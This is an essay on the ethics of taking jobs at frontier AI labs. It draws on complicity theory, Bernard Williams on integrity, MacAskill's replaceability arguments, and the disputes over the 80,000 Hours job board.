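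Ngo says that while he was at OpenAI, he took Sam Altman's version of the hardware-overhang argument at face value until he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. He compares people who reason about their own small effect to investors who think the market is a bubble and each plan to sell just before it bursts, but who together make the bubble bigger.

Ngo calls the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization". He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can calculate that reliably. But he is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't have great power. His objection differs from the essayist's because a better forecast might change the essayist's mind, while Ngo would want to know who made the forecast and what they stood to gain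 from it.

One person in the discussion replied that the size of the harm has to matter if Ngo wants the field to abandon its whole approach. Ngo answered that the field should treat claims about hard-to-check alternatives as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them had shown integrity, for instance by calling out a boss's harmful research plan. Students who have never had a boss with a harmful plan would struggle to meet that standard, and they are among the people career advisers talk to most. The other person objected that, although people do rationalise, there is no good alternative to estimating the effects of one's actions as honestly as possible. A norm that strict would also exclude a lot of good work.

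Jan Kulveit pointed out that refusing also has downsides. In early 2023 his research group in Prague saw several easy ways to make language models more capable and chose not to pursue or publish them. Nobody gives credit for work that a group didn't do, and for some time his group struggled to keep staff and raise money. He also observed that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI on principle, but would hardly have noticed him if he'd had the foresight never to join. A community that wants people to refuse lab jobs would therefore have to find ways to fund and respect those who do. Ngo thinks that a small group could start doing this and grow.

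### What a shared refusal could achieve

A lab can easily replace one engineer who turns it down, but losing a large share of the safety researchers it wants to hire would be more serious. Ellen compares refusing a lab job to a protest, which works better when more than one person turns up. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and explained that labs had not kept their side of the bargain, a whole community might start trying to restrain the labs. People who wanted 80,000 Hours to remove only OpenAI's jobs from its board were asking for a smaller step. 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that it disagreed about the harm.

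Ellen cares mostly about the message, but a boycott could also give safety researchers bargaining power. If labs can't hire engineers, satisfy politicians and reassure customers without them, researchers could ask for something in return, such as an outside inspector with the power to stop a release. This bargaining power and Ellen's complaint about safetywashing both depend on labs needing safety staff. If labs can manage well without them, a boycott won't win concessions, but the people who join don't strengthen the company much either.

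A partial boycott could make things worse. Someone replying to Ellen argued that less skilled people who cared less about safety would fill the jobs. He also thought that opinions inside an organisation tend to converge, so if a lab had fewer worried employees, the rest of the staff would soon worry less too. Ellen would rather see labs hire less talented and less respectable people. That makes sense if weaker recruits would slow the company down or make outsiders trust it less, but the boycott would backfire if the company kept its pace and became more careless.

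Most concrete plans for collective action rely on people who already work at labs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a pledge to stop capabilities work for some months, which would take effect only if enough researchers across all the frontier labs signed it, so nobody would have to stop work for a protest that too few others joined. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees, including some senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They gave up much less by signing a request than they would by stopping work.

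In the United States, an ordinary union can bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but generally not over business strategy. American labour law also excludes supervisors, probably including many people who lead research teams. Employees from abroad could lose their visas along with their jobs, and many others would give up valuable shares. Even if enough people promised to resign when a company crossed an agreed line, its managers could look for ways to keep going without technically crossing it.

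An employee could also refuse harmful work and wait for the company to fire her. Commenters discussed this plan in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* (2026), and one guessed that a lab would usually sideline her rather than make her a martyr. She would then keep her salary but have little influence.

All these plans are a problem for anyone who wants people to refuse jobs at a lab, because people who never take the jobs can't threaten to stop doing them. They can still make it harder for the lab to hire, and they have no shares to lose. But a lab would probably notice a walkout by its staff much sooner than a shortage of applicants.

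### Choosing for everyone who reasons like you

Ngo suggests that people should choose as though they were deciding for a much wider group, partly because others copy decisions they respect and each decision helps to establish what the field considers normal. Another of his reasons is that people with the same values and information, who think about a question in the same way, will tend to reach the same answer even if they never speak to each other.

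Suppose a lab wants to hire 100 alignment researchers, each of whom would do one unit of good there. If at least 80 of them refused, the lab would have to accept an outside inspector, who would do 200 units of good. A researcher who expects all the others to join gains nothing by refusing alone, so she joins. The others reason the same way, and together they do 100 units of good, though 200 would have been done if they had all refused.

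According to the correlated-choice argument, she was wrong to treat the other decisions as fixed. If all 100 people think alike, they will all join or all refuse, so she should compare the 100 units of good from everyone joining with the 200 from everyone refusing, and refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to act, because her refusal doesn't cause anyone else's. The argument also depends on how many people think like her. If only 30 of the 100 do, they lose 30 units of good by refusing, and the lab still doesn't have to accept the inspector.

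Carlsmith considers a similar argument about the companies themselves. It looks as if everyone would be better off if all the labs stopped racing, so perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it would want all of them to follow, and stop. He replies that some developers give every sign that they would keep racing whatever the others did. Their choices don't follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its decision as a decision for them too.

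That is a strong reply to the claim that Anthropic should shut down by itself. It is a weaker reply to a boycott by researchers, which would need enough of them to refuse but wouldn't need reckless companies to cooperate. The boycott's effect would still be limited, because a company that sees no use for safety staff could carry on without them, and the researchers might end up with bargaining power only over the labs that already listened to them.

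Choosing for a group doesn't always mean refusing, either. A researcher might, for example, want everyone like her to take a security job if they could afford to leave it, and to refuse everything else. Ngo admits that his principle is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions. He asks them to say publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, and to admit it when those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

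An engineer who accepts the correlated-choice argument might turn down a job even though she is convinced that she would make the lab a little safer. She may be thinking entirely about the consequences of a whole group refusing together, though a defender of joining could easily mistake her refusal for a wish to stay morally pure. She would have to reconsider if she learned that hardly anyone else reasons as she does.

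## Complicity and integrity as reasons to refuse

Suppose an engineer is convinced that she would do more good than harm at a lab, and that her refusing the job wouldn't lead anyone else to refuse. She might still turn it down because she thinks the company is doing something wrong and doesn't want to be part of it. Philosophers have developed several versions of this objection, mostly while thinking about weapons, war and medicine.

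### George and the keener chemist

The best-known version comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Smart defended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and Williams attacked it, partly with a story about a chemist.

George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue without George, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will speed up the research. He confides that this other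 man's zeal alarms him, which is one reason he wants George to have the job.

A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job and would find the answer obvious, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams called negative responsibility. If George refuses, they count the keener man's extra progress against George. Williams objected that the keener man acts on his own aims. George would be arranging his working life around those aims, working on weapons himself to keep the other man from advancing the research faster.

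People build their lives around some commitments, and Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to give one up whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation. He called this an attack on the man's integrity. His objection goes beyond George's distress, which a utilitarian could add to the calculation. If George treats his opposition to the weapons as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against a salary, he has stopped treating it as a judgement about what is right.

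Williams wrote that such considerations do not by themselves solve practical dilemmas. He paired George's case with that of Jim, a botanist who comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian answer, that Jim should accept, was probably correct, but he left open why the objection is weaker here than in George's case. He suggested asking how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed, and how much it matters that the people in danger are standing in front of Jim.

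An engineer who wants to cite George therefore has to ask whether her situation is more like Jim's. If her refusal would leave a lab with a slightly worse research team, her case is close to George's. If she could noticeably lower the chance that everyone dies, far more is at stake than in Jim's case, although she can't be sure of the result.

An alignment researcher's job may also be unlike George's. He would be making weapons, though slowly, whereas she is more like a chemist hired to stop the laboratory's gas from leaking. A closer match for George would be someone who takes a job in model training to keep a more reckless person out of it. Williams also conceded that the story may artificially limit George's alternatives. Most people the labs want to hire have other offers, so they can refuse without harming their children.

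### Answering for what a group does

George would at least slow the research down by taking the job, but Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* is concerned with harms that groups cause together, including those in which one member makes almost no difference. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, illustrates this with the Allied bombing of Dresden. An airman could truthfully say that the same number of people would have died without him, but Levine thinks there would be something morally defective about him if he concluded that he needn't care. He is connected to the deaths in a way that someone at home in Iowa isn't, and he owes something because of it, such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war.

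Kutz holds that people are accountable for a wrong or harm they intentionally participate in, "independently of the actual difference" they make. People participate intentionally when they act in order to do their part in something a group does together. The airman participates intentionally if he means to fly his part of the raid, even if he doesn't want civilians to die.

If Kutz is right, an employee can't escape accountability by saying that the lab would have hired someone else. But his principle applies only where the group is doing something wrong or harmful, and even then it doesn't always rule out taking part. Someone could have a good enough reason to join and still have to answer for what the lab did while she was there. An alignment researcher in that position might owe the public an honest account of what she saw, even if doing so hurt her career.

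A safety researcher at a frontier lab could object that she isn't participating in anything wrong, because the company is trying to build superintelligence and she is trying to stop it from killing people. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how one describes the company's activity. If the activity is building the next model, she contributes to it, because customers won't buy a model that ignores instructions. If it is winning a race against other companies, she may not want to take part.

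Lawson (2013) would make it harder for a lab employee to avoid blame by choosing how to describe her work, because he thinks people are blameworthy for collective harms when they knowingly participate, whatever they intend. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* focuses on the job instead of the intention, and proposes that a professional can be complicit because her role depends on the principles by which her organisation runs. An alignment researcher may privately want the company to stop, but her role depends on there being another model to align.

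Knowing participation is too broad a test for complicity. The lab's cleaners and electricity suppliers know roughly what the company does, and a useful account has to distinguish them from the people who train the models.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to do this in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They draw on emergency medicine in conflict zones, where aid workers can keep people alive while also supplying a warlord.

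Lepora and Goodin use the word "complicity" more narrowly than Kutz does. In their 2017 précis of their book, a complicit person makes a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, someone else do wrong. People who commit the wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. Someone whose act could not have contributed at all isn't complicit, although she may have done something else to be ashamed of.

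How much blame a complicit person deserves depends on four factors, which the book states roughly as follows:

1. How bad the main wrong is.
2. How responsible the helper is for her own act. She must have acted voluntarily, and she must have known, or been in a position where she could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the thing she contributed to was wrong.
3. How much her act contributed to the wrong, or might have contributed.
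4. How far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out a formula in which blame equals responsibility times badness times contribution, plus responsibility times shared purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility in this sense, so both terms are zero and she deserves no blame. Because shared purpose appears only in the second term, a helper who detests the wrongdoer's aims can still deserve blame for her contribution.

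The contribution factor depends partly on how close the helper's act is to the wrong, whether she can reverse it, and how essential it is. An essential contribution is one without which the wrong wouldn't happen in any similar situation. A back-up assassin isn't essential if the first assassin hits the target, but he is potentially essential, because the first might miss. An easily replaceable employee is in a similar position, so her replaceability should reduce her share of the blame without removing it.

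The first factor is how bad the wrong is, regardless of the wrongdoer's character. Lepora and Goodin discuss a man who kills a woman because someone else threatens to murder his wife. The killer has done the worse thing, but the person who threatened him deserves more blame. An employee therefore can't reduce her own complicity by saying that her chief executive means well, because if he is doing something terrible, she is still helping him do it.

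Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. They would still call it a wrong, because they would rather admit that a lesser evil is an evil than say that good intentions make it innocent.

Catholic moral theologians have an older way of making these distinctions, which owes much to Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century. They never permit formal cooperation, which means helping someone do wrong while intending the wrong oneself, as when a locksmith opens a safe for a burglar in return for a share of the money. Material cooperation means helping without that intention, as when a shopkeeper sells the burglar a torch, suspecting what it's for.

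Most theologians think a material cooperator who carries out part of the wrongful act herself is no more justified than a formal one, at least when the wrong is grave. Otherwise she may help if her own act isn't wrong in itself and she has a serious enough reason. She needs a stronger reason if the wrong is worse, if her help is closer to it, or if the wrongdoer would struggle without her. She also has to avoid what theologians call scandal, which is leading others into wrongdoing by example.

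A theologian can therefore tell an aid worker who had a good enough reason that she did nothing wrong. Lepora and Goodin would tell her that she was right to do it but that some wrong remains. The difference affects how she should behave afterwards, including whether she should keep looking for a way to stop.

### Three people at one lab

Assume for now that a lab does wrong by building AI systems that it may be unable to control. An alignment researcher, a security engineer and a salesperson work there, and each knows about the danger.

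The security engineer protects the model's weights from theft. She helps keep the company running, so Kutz might hold her accountable for a share of what it does if she sees her work as part of a joint project. But her contribution to the wrong is remote, because the company could build the same dangerous model with worse security. She also doesn't share the company's purpose if she only wants to prevent theft. A theologian would call this remote material cooperation and accept it for a strong reason, which she has, since a stolen model could do enormous harm. She would have to reconsider if the company began to cite its good security as a reason to build something more dangerous.

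The salesperson doesn't want a catastrophe any more than her colleagues do, but she may share the purpose that makes the company's conduct wrong. If she wants it to win the race to superintelligence, she cooperates formally on a strict reading, because racing is the wrong in question. If she would be equally happy selling accounting software, her cooperation is material, but then it is hard to see what serious reason she has for it, since she could earn a living that way instead. Under Kutz's principle, it makes little difference that each of her contracts is a tiny share of revenue, because a sales team sets out to bring in money together.

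The alignment researcher is the hardest to classify, because her job title is a poor guide to how much she contributes. If she studies a finished model to find out whether it deceives its users, and publishes the results, she may contribute almost nothing to the wrong. If she runs the part of training that turns a raw model into a product, she does part of the building herself. Lepora and Goodin might then call her a co-principal, and a theologian might refuse to excuse her even though she hates the race.

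Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the company's wrong has a badness of 100 and all three employees are fully responsible. The security engineer contributes 1%, the researcher 3% and the salesperson 4%, and only the salesperson shares the company's purpose, which adds 5 points. In Reagle's version of the formula, the security engineer scores 1, the researcher 3 and the salesperson 9. But if the researcher invents a method that makes the product possible, raising her contribution to 20%, her score becomes 20. The people who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback could therefore deserve more blame than anyone who sold the chatbots it improved. They would also have a better excuse, though, if they couldn't have known what would come of it.

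### Is refusing self-indulgent?

A defender of lab jobs might reply that all this concerns the engineer's own moral purity, when she should be thinking about the people who could die. Williams discussed this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He thought it attributed a particular motive to people who refuse, and that many of them don't have it.

A morally self-indulgent person cares less about other people than about himself as someone who cares about them. Williams compares this with love, where a man might sacrifice the general good because he loves Isolde or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan. An engineer might likewise refuse to work for a company because she is horrified by what it is doing or because she enjoys being the sort of person who refuses, and only the second motive is self-indulgent.

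Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams describes a man who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons someone who depends on him, but whose real concern is his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian. An engineer who joins a lab because she is proud of doing what more squeamish people won't could be self-indulgent in the same way, though nobody could tell from her choice alone.

People who refuse sometimes say that if this is going to happen, it won't happen through them. Williams observes that we can't tell a speaker's motive from the words "not through me." The speaker may fear contamination, be too proud to let someone else's threats dictate what he does, or simply hate the act. Integrity isn't a motive either. Someone with integrity acts on what he cares about most, and he doesn't need to think about his integrity while doing so.

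Whether a person sacrifices something for his choice is some evidence of his motive. Williams says that a man can admire his own virtue while making a large sacrifice, but that this is less likely. Coxon left before his shares vested, which suggests that he didn't leave out of vanity. But Williams warns that it isn't at all easy to tell which motive is present, in oneself or in anyone else.

He also limits the discussion to what he calls a reliable choice, where it is beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to a worse outcome. He adds that the more horrible an act is, the more certain its good result has to be. No job offer from a lab meets that standard. A candidate who refuses usually has at least some doubt about whether joining would help, so it is rarely accurate to accuse her of letting people die to keep her hands clean.

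Williams is just as severe with people who avoid the problem by insisting that the distasteful act never works, and he calls one version of this argument "a cop-out". He says both sides tend to look for arguments about consequences to support feelings that come from somewhere else. A critic who thinks lab work is wrong in itself should say so, even if he also believes the work won't make anyone safer.

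His last argument is about character. Nobody can truly hate cruelty or injustice and also set that feeling aside every time a calculation requires it. Anyone who wants AI researchers to have a strong aversion to gambling with other people's lives should therefore expect some of them to refuse jobs in which they would have done good. That loss may be worth accepting, because the same aversion could make a researcher refuse when a company asks for something worse. But the argument doesn't show that refusing is right in a particular case, since a person with an admirable character can still make a choice that leads to deaths.

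Defenders of lab work sometimes suggest that somebody has to get their hands dirty. The phrase is familiar from a debate about politicians. In a 1973 essay, Michael Walzer imagined a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find out where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order but would still be guilty of a moral crime, and that a good man would know he was guilty.

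Williams set such cases aside, partly because a politician has a special relation to the public. Citizens expect him to produce results, and everyone can know that this may require ugly acts. Lab employees don't have that relation, since nobody elected them to take risks on the public's behalf. Government officials who work on AI have a better claim to Walzer's defence. But Walzer's idea that guilt can remain after a justified choice applies to anyone, and a lab employee who feels no discomfort may have stopped considering some of the job's moral drawbacks.

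### MacAskill's replies, and a critic's answer

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, tried to answer both the objection from harm and the objection from integrity. He was writing about people who take well-paid jobs in harmful industries and give much of the money away. An alignment researcher does good through the job itself, but MacAskill's replies can be adapted to her case.

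MacAskill's first reply to the objection from harm uses a petrochemical engineer named Sophie. If she turns the job down, someone else will take it and emit at least as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off because she accepted, and the people she helps with her donations are better off. MacAskill compares her to Jim, since even the apparent victims would want her to take the job. The comparison works fairly well for extinction, because everyone shares that risk and an employee who lowers it lowers it for everyone. But it works only if the employee does no more harm than her replacement would, which a talented person in a capabilities role can't assume.

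A job often changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat will harm different poor people from those her replacement would have harmed. MacAskill replies that she doesn't intend the harm, and that causing unintended harm can be justified if it prevents or outweighs a much greater one. He compares this to bombing a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. But he accepts that harm counts for more than an equal benefit, so on this view it would be wrong to bomb the factory if that killed 100 civilians to save 101. To justify taking a job at a lab, a candidate would therefore need to expect to do much more good than harm, not just slightly more.

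MacAskill challenges anyone who objects to working for an immoral organisation to explain the case of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for it. His case is a strong objection to a rule against ever working for wrongdoers. But Schindler also ran his factories badly on purpose, and a salesperson who deliberately sold badly would soon be fired. Lepora and Goodin can also answer MacAskill's challenge by saying that Schindler contributed to a terrible wrong and was right to do so.

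On integrity, MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but argues that many people aren't like George. Some have no deep commitment against the industry, and many students haven't formed any deep commitments yet. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for an oil company because she wants to limit climate change. If she could limit it more by taking the job and giving her salary away, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise her attitude. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx's work.

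The Engels example shows that integrity can be a reason to join. Carlsmith has spent years trying to reduce the danger from AI, and he could say that joining Anthropic expresses that commitment. But MacAskill's argument about mistakes works only if the commitment against the industry is a means to something else. George might oppose chemical weapons because they kill people, in which case slowing the research would serve his purpose. Or he might think that nobody should make them, including him, in which case he hasn't misunderstood anything. The remark about students is also less comforting than it looks, because if a first job helps shape what sort of person someone becomes, she has reason to choose it carefully.

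A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn't work for Wall Street*, objects that the replaceability argument has no moral limit of its own. Someone will always be willing to work as a drug dealer, so a kinder person could justify taking his place. MacAskill excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as being a hit man, partly because a morally sensitive person couldn't bring herself to do the work. The critic doubts this, since people who do dreadful things usually think of themselves as good. She points out that the drug lord Pablo Escobar built schools and health centres.

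She discusses only MacAskill's reasons about consequences, but he says there are also strong reasons of other kinds against such careers. Her criticism therefore defeats the argument that someone else would do the job anyway when that argument is used alone, but not his whole position. In a comment on her post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a clearer limit, which is that replaceability may count when a job's harms are indirect but not when the job involves gross violations of people's rights.

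The critic replied with the example of ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison that is harmless alone but fatal combined with the other nine. None of them kills him alone, yet all ten have a reprehensible job. Her example is closer to a lab than Chappell's distinction between direct and indirect harm allows, because no employee builds a dangerous model alone. But the analogy holds only if building dangerous models is comparable to poisoning someone.

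### A wrong or a disputed gamble?

Unlike poisoners, who know what the poison will do, people who build advanced AI disagree about whether it will hurt anyone. Most of them expect large benefits, perhaps including cures for diseases that kill many people. If building it is a reasonable gamble, the objection fails because employees have no wrong to be complicit in.

Every useful technology puts people at risk without their individual consent. Planes fly over houses, and nobody thinks the pilots are violating the rights of the people below. But governments license aircraft, the risk to any one house is tiny, and the airline can compensate people if something falls on them. A company that caused human extinction could compensate nobody. Some people at the labs also estimate that the risk they are taking is far higher than any aviation authority would allow.

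Disagreement about the odds of disaster is a better defense for some people than for others. A lab founder who has studied the question and sincerely thinks the danger is negligible may be mistaken, but he isn't knowingly risking anyone's life. An executive who believes there is at least a 10% chance of disaster can't defend himself by citing other people's optimism. And no one is entitled to go ahead just because experts disagree. Two surgeons can reasonably disagree about whether an operation is too dangerous, but neither may perform it without the patient's consent.

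Nobody could get the consent of eight billion people, and requiring it would forbid much besides AI. The nearest substitute is a decision by governments that answer to those people and understand the danger. Without such a decision, it is plausibly wrong for a company to build AI that it thinks has a serious chance of causing catastrophe, even if everything turns out well, just as it is wrong to drive drunk even if the driver gets home safely.

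The company can still argue that others would build the same thing less carefully. If that is true, and its own work lowers the overall danger, it resembles Jim more than the drunk driver. If its work adds to the danger by pushing competitors to go faster, the defence fails. Outsiders can't easily check which is true, and the company has an incentive to believe the version that favours it. Someone can therefore have good grounds for judging that the company is doing wrong, and someone who disagrees needn't be dishonest or careless.

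### What employees knew, or should have known

Even if a lab does wrong, its employees may not all be to blame. A person who believes there is a substantial chance of disaster, thinks the company has no right to take that risk and trains larger models anyway for the money is culpable, because she acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing and knows that it is wrong. Most people with her skills could find other well-paid work, so she can't say she was forced. An employee whose visa depends on the job has a partial excuse, because her choice is less free, but she isn't coerced like a bank teller with a gun to her head.

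An employee who has never thought about the danger may be negligent. Lepora and Goodin say people should have known something if they could have found it out and ought to have made the effort. How much effort they should make depends on the stakes and on how easy the information is to find. Someone who joined a small research group ten years ago could be forgiven for not foreseeing what it would become, but a person joining a lab's sales team in 2026 can learn in an afternoon that its own senior researchers fear the technology.

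Someone who looks into the question and reaches a different answer is harder to call negligent. Experts who have spent years on it disagree, so being wrong doesn't by itself put her at fault. She could be at fault for how she reached her answer, for instance if she read only what her colleagues recommended or stopped looking as soon as she found an argument that let her keep the job. But if she inquired honestly and concluded that the work was safe or that her part of it reduced the danger, she is neither culpable nor negligent, even if she is wrong.

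Colleagues can also affect how much a person is blameworthy for. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan argue that members of a group that does harm become blameworthy for more of one another's contributions when they share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what they are doing. They add that luck affects how much a person is blameworthy for, but that she mostly controls how blameworthy she is. When senior staff publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, it became harder for anyone at Anthropic to treat the danger as a private worry. A colleague who carried on as before may have more to answer for, even if her job didn't change that week.

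Alignment researchers can't plead ignorance of the danger, because it is usually why they took the job. If the company is doing wrong, they have to defend their part in it by showing that they contribute little to the wrong or prevent something much worse. They also influence people who know less than they do. If a researcher doubts that the safety team has things under control but tells a nervous colleague in model training that it does, she contributes to whatever that colleague builds next.

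## Whether recommending a lab job endorses the lab

Critics usually accuse a career adviser who sends people to a lab of lending the company her good name, since she doesn't train or sell its models herself. 80,000 Hours has faced this complaint about its job board since at least 2023, and replies that it endorses particular jobs, not the companies that offer them. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what a person does when she recommends a job, and she can do several things at once.

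### The complaints of 2023

In May 2023 Ellen, who thinks safety research at labs does net harm, wrote to 80,000 Hours' staff about their job board. According to Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including some that looked more like lobbying or engineering support, and didn't warn applicants about how the companies had behaved. The line at the top was "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career."

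Staff answered that their articles explained the policy, and they removed one listing. In June they published the first version of their guide to lab jobs and linked to it from the labs' listings. When Ellen complained again in February 2024, this time publicly, staff discovered that the links had accidentally disappeared a few weeks earlier. They restored the links and removed one more job, for a prompt engineer and librarian, which they decided wasn't good enough to list.

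Another critic used a Twitter poll to ask followers of effective altruism (the movement for doing as much good as possible, which includes 80,000 Hours) whether they knew that the board included jobs meant mainly to build career capital, with no way to tell which ones. Of about 140 respondents, 55% hadn't known and thought it mattered. Respondents chose to take part, so the exact figure is unreliable. But they probably knew 80,000 Hours better than a stranger who finds the board through a search engine, and if they had misread it, strangers probably had too.

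80,000 Hours rewrote its explanations and said it would mark the organisations it thought most promising. By September 2023 the critic considered the problem mostly solved, but in August 2026 he or she looked at the board and called it misleading again. The poll didn't measure whether people thought 80,000 Hours approved of the employers. Someone in the later dispute said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of the board's users thought so. He said a survey showing a share that low would make him more favourable to the board's approach, but nobody appears to have run one.

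### Raemon's call to drop OpenAI

The bigger dispute came in July 2024. Several safety researchers had resigned from OpenAI that spring, and the public had learned that the company pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, a writer who posts as Raemon called on 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop advertising any OpenAI jobs. He also cited OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power it had promised its main safety team, and a former board member's account of how Sam Altman had misled the board.

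Raemon's objection was narrower than that of critics who oppose all lab work. He thought some people should perhaps still go to OpenAI, and he didn't mind 80,000 Hours publishing articles that weighed the arguments. He objected to "systematically funneling talent" there through a public list. He thought doing good inside OpenAI would take someone who could get along with its managers for years without adopting their views, and he doubted that a job board would find such people. He later guessed that working there was worth discussing only for about the top 0.5% of effective altruists, most of whom wouldn't need a job board to hear about the role.

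He raised the purity objection against himself: "Are you sure you're not running afoul of misguided purity instincts?" He answered that he would like to live in a world where people could simply refuse to work with companies that do great harm, but that some good people may have to work with them anyway. He favoured delisting OpenAI because working with it didn't seem to be helping. Two waves of alignment researchers had left the company, and several people in the second had said they no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He gave little weight to the first wave's silence because he guessed that most of them had signed agreements not to criticise the company.

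That answer means Raemon doesn't hold the purity objection in its strict sense, that taking part is wrong whatever the effects. He also described what might change his mind, such as Altman leaving, or senior leaders admitting what had gone wrong and holding people accountable for it. Someone who held the strict view would have no reason to name such conditions.

Raemon's case for removing security jobs was weaker. He found the argument for these jobs plausible but wanted to remove them too, to put pressure on a company he thought had exploited effective altruists. He admitted he had no decisive argument for this. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, a commenter asked whether anybody at OpenAI would care about a missing listing. Raemon agreed that nobody would, but he was more concerned with what the listing led his own community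 to believe.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied publicly. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he didn't think of the board as endorsing organisations. He said it existed to show people jobs where they could work on important problems or prepare to do so, and that sometimes those jobs were at places whose mission he disagreed with.

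After the spring's news, Barnes had already narrowed the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI advertised. He thought the security jobs would do good even if the company was reckless. He also kept the safety research jobs, although he expected the people in them to lack political power.

This was a change of policy. One of Raemon's readers pointed out that only that February, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours had written that working in labs could be the best step for some people, "even in non-safety roles", and had called this the core reason for listing such jobs.

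Some readers thought the narrowing missed the point. Linda, who organises AI safety groups, told Barnes that it didn't matter how he conceptualised the board: "It matters how it looks, and it looks like an endorsement." She said people who trusted 80,000 Hours would see the listing and conclude that OpenAI was a good place to work. She was considering telling other organisers to boycott 80,000 Hours until it at least added warnings.

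Barnes granted that implied endorsement could be a problem, and rewrote the note that accompanied OpenAI's jobs twice within about a month.

| Date | Note on OpenAI's listings |
|---|---|
| Before the dispute | A "leading" company with teams working on alignment, policy and security, which was also "the subject of news stories relating to their safety work" |
| 5 July 2024 | "We recommend specific positions"; 80,000 Hours does not necessarily recommend other jobs there |
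| About a month later | A "frontier" company; "We post specific opportunities"; links to concerns about doing harm and about how OpenAI treats its staff |

The first note was hardly a warning, since readers could mistake "news stories relating to their safety work" for praise. By the third note, an attentive applicant could at least find out why people were worried. Raemon called it an improvement, though Barnes suspected that the two still disagreed about important things.

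### Approving, vouching, implying, supplying

Someone who recommends a job may approve of the employer. She may vouch for the role by assuring the applicant that it is worth doing. Who she is and where she makes the recommendation may imply that she approves of the employer, even if she doesn't say so. And if the applicant takes the job, she has supplied the employer with labour.

Suppose a retired engineer thinks the owners of a chemical plant with a terrible accident record should be taken to court, and has said so in the local paper. When a former student asks him about work, he tells her that the plant badly needs a better safety inspector and that she should apply. He has recommended the job and, if she gets it, supplied the plant with a worker. But he hasn't approved of the owners, and nobody who heard the whole conversation would think he had.

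80,000 Hours similarly wrote in its job board's FAQ that a listing means "we endorse the role, not the organisation", and that it doesn't imply a good opinion of the employer's mission or other vacancies. This distinction isn't evasive, because the case for a security job, for instance, doesn't depend on thinking well of the company. If endorsing a lab means approving of it, 80,000 Hours can list the lab's jobs without endorsing it.

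80,000 Hours can't say that it merely passes on information, because it chooses which jobs to list. A general jobs website publishes almost any vacancy that an employer submits, so it supplies labour without vouching for anybody. When 80,000 Hours dropped the more senior health, animal welfare and climate jobs in July 2026, it wrote that it had "stopped recommending" such roles to experienced users. It also defended having a minimum standard for listings because this shows readers what it thinks the best options are. By its own account, then, posting a job means recommending it, so it is hard to see what Barnes achieved in 2024 by changing "recommend" to "post" in the note about OpenAI.

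The 2026 announcement also shows how recommending a job differs from approving of the employer. 80,000 Hours stopped recommending health charity jobs that summer because it had come to think that experienced people would do more good working on AI. It still admired the charities, called some opposing views reasonable, and directed readers to other job boards. If it can stop recommending an employer's jobs without disapproving of the employer, it can presumably also recommend jobs without approving.

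### Vouching for a job one hasn't seen

The philosopher Edward Hinchman describes giving advice as inviting someone to trust you. An adviser offers his own judgement for the listener to rely on, not just evidence for her to weigh. He therefore owes her careful judgement, and she can blame him if he was careless, even if the job happens to turn out well.

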